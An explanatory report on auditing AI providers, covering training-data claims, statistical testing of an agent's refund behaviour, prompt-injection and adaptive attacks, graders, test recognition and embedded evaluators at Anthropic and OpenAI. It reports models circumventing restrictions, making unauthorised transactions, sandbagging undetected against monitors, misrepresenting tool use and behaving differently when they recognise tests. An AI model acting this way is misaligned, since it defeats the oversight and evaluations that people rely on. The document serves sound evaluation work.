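AI providers are much less willing to promise that they obtained their training data lawfully. Anthropic instead promises to defend business customers against claims that their paid use of its service infringes intellectual property, and to pay the resulting judgments. This explicitly includes claims about Anthropic's training data. Such a promise may be worth more to the furniture shop than an assurance report, but it isn't evidence about where the data came from.

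To support a claim about provenance, the provider would need a record for each dataset showing:

- where the data came from, when, and who collected it;
- the licence or website terms that applied at the time;
- any signal from the website's owner refusing collection or AI training;
- the basis for using personal data, such as consent;
- what the provider later removed, and which models had already trained on it.

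Even complete records may not prove that a provider had the right to use its training data. If a provider buys a million photographs from an agency, the assessor can inspect the contract and the payment, but the agency may have had no right to sell some of the photographs. To check this, the assessor would have to trace a sample back to the photographers.

The law on training AI with copyrighted works is also unsettled. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in their case against OpenAI, which argues that American law permits the training as "fair use". The source of the copies matters too. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over pirated works it had used for training, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction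 OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026).

"Lawfully obtained" is a poor criterion because two competent assessors could disagree about it until the courts decide. A claim such as "We bought a copy of every book in this dataset" is much better. Baker Tilly suggests that companies define which data they may collect, from which sources, and under what legal and ethical conditions. An assessor can test whether staff followed these rules without deciding whether the rules satisfy copyright law.

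Existing reports cover little of this. None of the five SOC 2 categories addresses copyright. The privacy category deals with consent to the use of personal information, but OpenAI mentions only security and confidentiality when it describes its SOC 2 audit. The assessor also has no claim to test if the provider hasn't promised anything about where its training data came from.

### The EU's training-data summary

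The EU's AI Act makes some of this information public by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. A provider must name the large public datasets it used, name its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and describe how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content. For licensed data, it need only disclose that it has licences and what type of content they cover.

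A photographer whose small website falls in the other 90% won't find it on the list. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted sites, but they don't have to. The summary also doesn't help much in checking the no-training promise. Providers answer yes or no to whether they trained on users' interactions with their AI, so a provider that trains on consumer chats has to answer yes even if it never trains on business conversations.

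The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office may check that a provider filled in the template correctly, and can fine one that didn't, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work.

So far, many summaries are weak. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. AIAL gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both, so at least a small company can produce a detailed summary. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complained that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common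 Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version.

The Act doesn't require an independent assessor to check the summary, although the template would provide reasonable criteria for doing so. An assessor could recalculate the top 10% of domains from the crawler's logs and compare the named datasets with the files used in training. A clean report would mean the summary was accurate, but the photographer would still have to ask a court whether the training was legal.

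## Testing how the model behaves

The furniture shop needs evidence of how its support agent behaves to learn whether customers can trick it into paying false refunds. None of the shop's three SOC 2 reports supplied that evidence. If the vendor advertises that "the agent is safe", no assessor could give an opinion on that claim, because "safe", like "fair", has no agreed measure.

### From "the agent is safe" to a claim an assessor can test

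The vendor could instead claim: "Version 4.2 of the agent, with the instructions and payment tools our customers use, pays a refund without a matching order in fewer than 0.1% of refund conversations like those of January to June, at 95% confidence." This specifies the agent's version, its instructions and tools, the failure being measured, the maximum failure rate, the kind of conversations covered, and the confidence level.

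| Element | In the refund claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Paying a refund that matches no order | One assessor counts promises to pay as failures, another counts only payments |
| Conditions | Version 4.2 with the live instructions and tools | The vendor tests a version with stricter instructions |
| Population of inputs | Refund conversations like those of January to June | The vendor tests mostly honest customers |
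| Measure | Share of conversations with such a payment | Counting messages instead makes the rate look lower |
| Threshold | 0.1% | Any result can pass |
| Confidence | 95% | Twenty clean trials look like proof |

Small differences in the behaviour being tested can change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In one, Astra never tried to get around a second model's refusal to let it run a command. In the other, it looked for a way around a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, in 19% of runs. A provider could truthfully claim that its model "respects restrictions" by citing the first test, even though a critic could use the second to dispute the claim.

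Test conditions matter as much. OpenAI also put its models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. The older GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 7.4% with one. For Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. Users get the policy by default, so the lower figures are closer to what a customer would experience, unless their vendor removes the policy.

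A failure rate can easily mislead if it is measured over the wrong population. If 1% of refund conversations are attempts to cheat, and the agent grants a refund in 5% of those, it pays false refunds in only 0.05% of refund conversations. That meets the claim, even though 5% of attempts succeed. A shop worried about organised fraud should ask for the failure rate per attempt.

The threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. With 2,000 refund conversations a month and a $100 limit, a failure rate of 0.1% would cost the shop about $200 a month, which it could probably accept. Nobody would accept the same rate if each failure helped someone build a weapon.

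### Behaviour, test process or published results

An assessor who signs a report about model testing could be giving any of three opinions, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

In an opinion on behaviour, the assessor concludes that the agent meets the refund claim. The assessor must first be satisfied with the test, including where the conversations came from and how many there were, and then with the results.

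In an opinion on the test process, the auditor concludes that the vendor tests its agent as it says it does, for example by running the same 3,000 conversations before every release and investigating each false refund. The testing is a control, so it can work even when the agent does badly, provided the vendor then holds back the release.

In an opinion on published results, the assessor concludes that the figures on the vendor's website match its test records. The assessor can recalculate the scores from the stored answers, check the settings and rerun part of the test. This would be useful even for the largest developers. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A check of the settings might have caught the mistake before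 publication, but it wouldn't have shown whether Astra gives good medical advice.

The assessor also needs a record of the tests that the vendor didn't publish. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If a vendor tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the vendor could publish only that result.

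### How many clean trials a claim needs

The upper bound is easiest to calculate when the agent has no failures in testing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the agent would pass all *n* trials less than 5% of the time.

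| Trials, all without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The vendor therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure to support "below 0.1%". If one trial fails, it needs about 4,740 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. It should fix the number in advance, because a vendor that keeps adding trials until it gets a good result can eventually get one by chance. If it repairs the agent after a failure, the repaired agent is a new version and the count must start again.

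The last row of the table comes from an actual test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested OpenAI's models on roughly 100,000 public conversations and noted that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

These numbers are much larger than the samples accountants use for controls. An assessor who inspects 25 model changes and finds no deviations can conclude, at 90% confidence, only that the deviation rate is no higher than 8.8%. The limit is slightly lower if the 25 come from a list of just 140. This can be enough for a control because the assessor has also examined its design, and because a missing approval does no harm unless the change was faulty and no other check caught it. But every false refund loses the shop money, and at a rate of 8.8% it would pay 176 of them a month.

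### When 3,000 trials count as 545

The formula assumes that trials are independent, and they often aren't. Testers may write a few hundred prompts and have software produce variants of each. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size. An agent that isn't fooled by "I lost my receipt, please refund me" probably won't be fooled by "Refund me please, my receipt is gone" either, so the second trial adds little information.

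The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of variants per prompt and *r* is the correlation between their results. Suppose the vendor's 3,000 trials are ten variants each of 300 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the trials count as about 545 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the vendor would need 1,648 prompts with ten variants each, or 2,995 unrelated prompts without variants.

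If no trial fails, the assessor also cannot estimate the correlation from the results, since they are all the same. The assessor can estimate it from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed, or assume the worst case, in which variants of a prompt always succeed or fail together. In that case, the 3,000 trials count as only 300 and the bound is 1%.

Repeating the same prompt is still worthwhile, because a model's output is partly random. If the agent pays out on 10% of runs of one prompt, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while the chance that ten runs all miss it is 35%. In OpenAI's test, when the second model refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the set-up in only 0.3% of runs. A tester who stopped after 100 independent runs would have had a 74% chance of missing this. But repeats only cover prompts that testers have already thought of, so they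 don't replace new prompts.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

The assessor can find false refunds by comparing the payment log with the order records. Deciding whether the agent gave wrong advice about returns takes judgement, and testers now commonly use another language model as the grader.

A grader has two kinds of accuracy. If it looks for wrong answers, its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for both with a formula from 1978, originally for imperfect diagnostic tests:

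true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives realistic values for a grader's accuracy, though on a different task. It tested GPT-5.4 on deciding whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, and found a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs. If a grader this accurate flagged 6% of the agent's answers as wrong, the corrected error rate would be 0.028 ÷ 0.839, or 3.3%, and slightly more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

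The corrected rate is fragile, however, because the specificity rests on three errors among 94 dissimilar pairs. With six errors, the corrected rate would be below zero. The assessor therefore needs people to label enough answers to measure the grader's accuracy reliably. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones and approves 30% of answers overall. About 200 human-labelled answers then give a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues also show that carefully choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers reduces the number needed. A ten-point interval is narrow enough to support a claim such as "the agent is right about 80% of the time", but far too wide to test a threshold of 0.1%.

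For very low failure rates, the practical solution is to have people check the flagged answers. A grader with a specificity of 0.968 would wrongly flag about 96 of 3,000 answers from a perfect agent, which one person could read in an afternoon or two. Checking removes the false alarms, but the grader would still miss about 13% of wrong answers, so the vendor would need about 3,440 trials without a confirmed failure, rather than 2,995, to support "below 0.1%".

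The correction can also fail when the vendor reuses it for a new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, one grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers but 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this number, so dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error about elevenfold. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An assessor should therefore measure the grader again on the version being examined, even if the grader worked well on the previous version.

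### Attackers who keep trying

The formulas treat the test conversations as a random sample of future ones, but a fraudster doesn't choose prompts at random and will change tactics after each refusal.

OpenAI tests Astra both with a fixed set of attacks and with attackers that adapt to its replies. In the adaptive tests, if an attacker has ten attempts, the model passes only if it resists all ten. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in material an agent reads. On 1,810 selected attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. The two figures measure different things on different attacks, so a claim about resistance has to specify both the attacks and the number of attempts.

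VentureBeat reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that vary even more. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success by the 200th would be practically certain. The reported 78.6% suggests that some targets resisted nearly every attempt while others gave way quickly. A customer who runs one of the weaker targets can't see this difference from an average.

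Defences can also fit the test too closely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found that defences which did well on an existing set of malicious pop-ups failed about 92% of the time on new attack pages.

For these reasons, 2,995 trials of last year's tricks without a failure don't support a claim that fraudsters will succeed less than 0.1% of the time. An assessor can report that four testers spent 100 hours trying to obtain a false refund, what they tried and how often it worked. That would help the shop compare two agents, but it wouldn't give either agent's failure rate against next year's fraudsters.

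### Conversations unlike the test set

Honest customers' prompts also differ from those in test sets. Developers often choose test prompts for their difficulty, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its hardest prompts don't represent average use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict how often each would occur after release, and the researchers later compared these predictions with the actual rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

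When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that the difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts themselves. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An assessor who relied on the forecast to support a claim of "below 0.01%" would have been wrong.

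Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, which engineers may be able to fix. Changes in what users ask are harder to deal with. The study also left out conversations from business accounts and from OpenAI's API, so its rates don't directly apply to the furniture shop's agent, which reaches its model through another company's API. The vendor could use the same method on its own customers' past conversations if its contracts allow it. But simulating only the next reply would miss a trick that takes six messages.

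Outside assessors may not get private conversations, depending on their terms of access, so Sheahan and Carroll tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from it were within a factor of about three of the real failure rates on average. That is surprisingly good for such old data, but an estimate of 0.05% could easily mean a real rate of 0.15%, which is above the vendor's threshold. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Public chats would therefore be a poor basis for an opinion on the shop's agent, which looks up orders and pays out money.

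### Tests that don't measure what they name

A test can have thousands of independent trials and a perfect grader and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a "fraud resistance" test made up of multiple-choice questions measures knowledge of fraud, and an agent that answers every question correctly could still pay a fraudster.

Bean and colleagues looked for such problems with a team of 29 expert reviewers:

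- 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

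The review covers academic conference papers up to 2024, so it may not describe the private tests that developers use now. Still, an assessor can't assume that a well-known benchmark has suitable criteria. It may not be relevant to refunds, and if most of its questions came from whatever was easily available, the score doesn't apply to any population.

HealthBench shows how a test can also measure something unintended, in this case the length of answers. Long answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something the graders reward. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before any adjustment for length, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 57.0 to 56.5 after OpenAI's adjustment. Either ranking could be right, depending on whether the reader wants thorough answers or short ones. A provider that chose the adjustment after seeing the scores could pick the ranking it preferred,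 so the criteria should fix the adjustment beforehand.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested, as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. More trials wouldn't help, because all of them would measure the model's behaviour in tests it can detect.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It labelled simulated conversations based on real ones as tests at close to the rate for real conversations. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, reports the same problem in tests of whether web-browsing agents follow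 hidden malicious instructions. Across six models, four benchmarks and 4,608 records, the models classified more than half of the records on every benchmark as tests.

Researchers have searched models' written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably a test", but this is becoming less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was in a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. An assessor who searched only the written reasoning would have thought that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

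Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, while saying nothing about tests in its reasoning, so that they could check detection tools against a known answer. They tried three families of tools, including ten versions of one and 22 of another, and none was reliable. But the trained model mostly reacted to exam-style questions. It marked 99.7% of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU but only 5.0% from HarmBench, a safety test, which is less than the 14.8% it marked in ordinary WildChat conversations. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exams than about safety tests.

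It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting studies. One found that mentioning being tested has little effect on open models' answers. Another found that it makes Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety benchmark. In a third, models trained on documents about how tests work scored as safer without mentioning tests. Li and colleagues report a causal effect in web-browsing agents. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

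These findings may all be correct, since the studies used different models and tests. For an assessor, even a modest effect can be large compared with the threshold. If an agent pays false refunds in 0.05% of the tests it recognises as tests and 0.15% of real conversations, most researchers would call the difference small. But if the threshold lies between those two rates, the agent would pass the test and still exceed the threshold with real customers.

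The vendor can reduce this risk by basing the test on real conversations and removing clues such as a customer called "Test User". The assessor can also ask a model to sort test conversations from real ones. If it can't tell them apart, the test is at least realistic enough to fool that model. Once the agent is in use, the assessor can compare its test results with a sample of real refunds.

### Whether an assessor can give reasonable assurance

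Sceptics argue that reasonable assurance on a model's behaviour is impossible because people can type anything, attackers invent new tricks, and the model may act differently when it recognises a test. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, wrote that seeing far fewer problems in a future model could increase its concern, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR considers this "impossible to validate" with traditional tests before release, since it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI's findings on Astra partly support this worry. When researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, though OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions overall.

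Reasonable assurance has never meant certainty, and assessors can choose which claims it covers. Nobody expects a Type 2 report to rule out every future break-in, and a claim about a model's behaviour can have similar limits.

Both sides are right about different claims:

| Claim about the support agent | Is reasonable assurance possible? |
|---|---|
| "It is safe" | No, because there are no suitable criteria |
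| "It paid no false refunds in these 3,000 trials" | Yes, because this is a fact about a finished test |
| "Version 4.2 pays false refunds in fewer than 0.1% of conversations like those of January to June" | Yes, with enough varied trials, a random sample of real conversations and a realistic test |
| "Fraudsters can't obtain a false refund" | No, because testers can't try every trick |
| "It causes a disaster less than once in 10 million conversations" | Not by sampling, which would take about 30 million clean trials |

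The third claim is the most useful, but it is harder to support than it looks. The assessor would have to replay whole conversations in a copy of the vendor's system with the payment tools attached, because a fault in the copy could cause another 21-fold error. The opinion would also stop applying when the vendor changes the model, so somebody would have to repeat the tests after updates. The quarterly retests that AIUC-1 requires help with this only if the scheme also sets a pass mark.

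The last claim matters most to governments. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest choosing conversations in which failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. This could considerably reduce the number of trials, but only for dangers that somebody already knows how to look for. For other dangers, an assessor can examine and give an opinion on the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and limits on what it can do.

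Narrow claims are easier to support, but they can miss important harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessments could overlook the harms that affect people most, and gives New York City's hiring audits as an example of rules with too narrow a scope. The furniture shop's agent could get an excellent report on false refunds and still read out other customers' addresses to anyone who asks. Before the shop pays for a test of behaviour, it should list the five or six things it most wants the agent not to do, and check that the vendor's claims cover them.

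## Who does the assessing, and on what terms

An assessor who signs an opinion on the furniture shop's refund claim has to know how fraudsters attack an AI agent and how to tell whether the vendor has handed over all its test records. Specialist evaluators usually have the first skill and accountants the second. They also face different consequences if their opinion is wrong.

| | Skill with AI models | Discipline about evidence | Professional duties | Liability |
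|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Varies; some hire specialists | Written standards for tests, records and opinions | Licence, independence rules, peer review | Clients, and sometimes readers, can sue |
| Certification bodies | Varies; strongest on management systems | Fixed audit procedures | If accredited, no selling advice to clients | If accredited, insurance or an equivalent |
| Specialist AI evaluators | Usually the strongest | Research methods, with no common standard for an opinion | Mostly policies they write themselves | Limited, since a small nonprofit has little to lose in court |
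| Government institutes | Strong in the few countries that have one | Research methods | Rules for public servants | Customers would find it hard to sue |

An accounting firm can hire people who know how to attack models, but under ISAE 3000 it keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, even when it relies on their work. A specialist evaluator already has the technical skill, but to issue assurance reports it would have to find an insurer and learn to document every test well enough for an outsider to check.

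Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, don't depend on company fees and may know things about weapons that a private firm can't. But they don't write reports for ordinary businesses such as furniture shops. Their work also has critics, as the title of Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* shows.

The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. That seems about right, since the skills exist but no single profession has all of them.

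### What the assessor gets to see

An assessor with access only to outputs sends prompts and reads the replies, as any customer could. This can show whether the refund agent pays false refunds, but not why it paid one or whether the company supplied the version its customers use.

An assessor with access to a model's internals may also be able to read its raw "chain of thought" (the reasoning it writes before its answer) or compare "checkpoints" (the copies a developer saves during training). For example, the assessor might learn from the raw reasoning that a model refused to help with a cyberattack because the request looked like a test.

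Many claims are about the provider's practices rather than the model. To check "we investigate every unauthorised action by our agents", an assessor needs to read the incident records and talk to staff, who may remember an incident that nobody recorded.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot shows that four competitors can give an outsider fairly deep access.

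Access is useful only to an assessor who can use it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". Сизов explains in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

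METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, and even call them unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

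Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Like those examiners, METR's team has desks and laptops at the company, but it lacks their legal powers. Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers "No", adding that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough.

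I think Gyges is right about authority but too pessimistic about the rest. METR can embarrass a company even though it can't stop a release. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

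### A report with most of the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

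METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. That right is far broader than the narrow categories Anthropic announced in October, but the work began on 12 August, so older terms may explain the difference. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

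A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day, in a letter of the same title, to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has a good point, because a fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence but a much weaker reason not to show it to anyone.

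Readers of METR's report, like readers of a SOC 2 report, don't see the assessor's working papers. For a SOC 2 report, a peer reviewer can check the accounting firm's files to see whether the evidence supports the opinion, but readers of METR's report have to trust METR.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements are with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside the models.

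Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers told NPR the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, one of the four assessors, agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

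The table compares two of OpenAI's agreements with the terms Anthropic announced in October. The details about Apollo's team come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good |
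| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may disclose about this | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

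METR's assessment for OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns.

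OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is partly ordinary caution, since accountants don't rely on interviews alone either, but it causes a problem when only staff know something. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week in May, and the logs for that week are missing. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

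Transluce's agreement has a different gap. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them.

Publication may also be delayed. OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before the findings were published. A delay is sensible for a security hole, because a description would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding such as "these tests don't detect deception", because it mainly leaves people relying on the tests for longer.

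### Why these findings aren't assurance opinions

METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the impression that it was an auditor. It hadn't intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

METR's estimate that the rate of AI progress has doubled doesn't fit the form of an assurance opinion. Anthropic hadn't claimed a rate for METR to confirm, and there are no agreed criteria for measuring one. METR did the measuring itself and reported that the result was uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different reasonable choices of analysis. A reader interested in the speed of AI progress would probably prefer this estimate to a clean opinion on a narrower claim.

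In its May review, METR concluded, roughly, that the company was right but hadn't shown it. An accountant's opinion has no standard wording for this. An assessor who found enough evidence elsewhere could give an unqualified opinion on the claim, and readers might never learn that the company's own argument was poor.

Apollo's work comes closest to an assurance engagement because it starts with four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion" and "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use". But these claims have no threshold, and the second is as hard to support as a provider's promise never to train on business conversations.

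Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make standardised claims about losing control of AI and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. If Cotra is right, the redactions matter even more than they would in a mature field like accounting, where the methods are already well known. Other researchers can't improve a method for detecting subversion if they can't see the evidence it produced.

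The objection is weaker for ordinary controls. Whether Anthropic reviewed every incident in its log is a question an accounting firm could answer tomorrow.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposes a scale for comparing audits of the most advanced AI developers. The scale runs from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4.

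| Level | What it requires, in outline |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An audit of particular AI systems over a limited time, with limited access; close to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Deeper access to non-public information and a look at how the whole company manages risk, not just its systems |
| AAL-3 | Continuing oversight, with much less reliance on the company's own account |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that would hold up even against a company trying to deceive the auditor, strong enough for an international treaty |

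AVERI suggests AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

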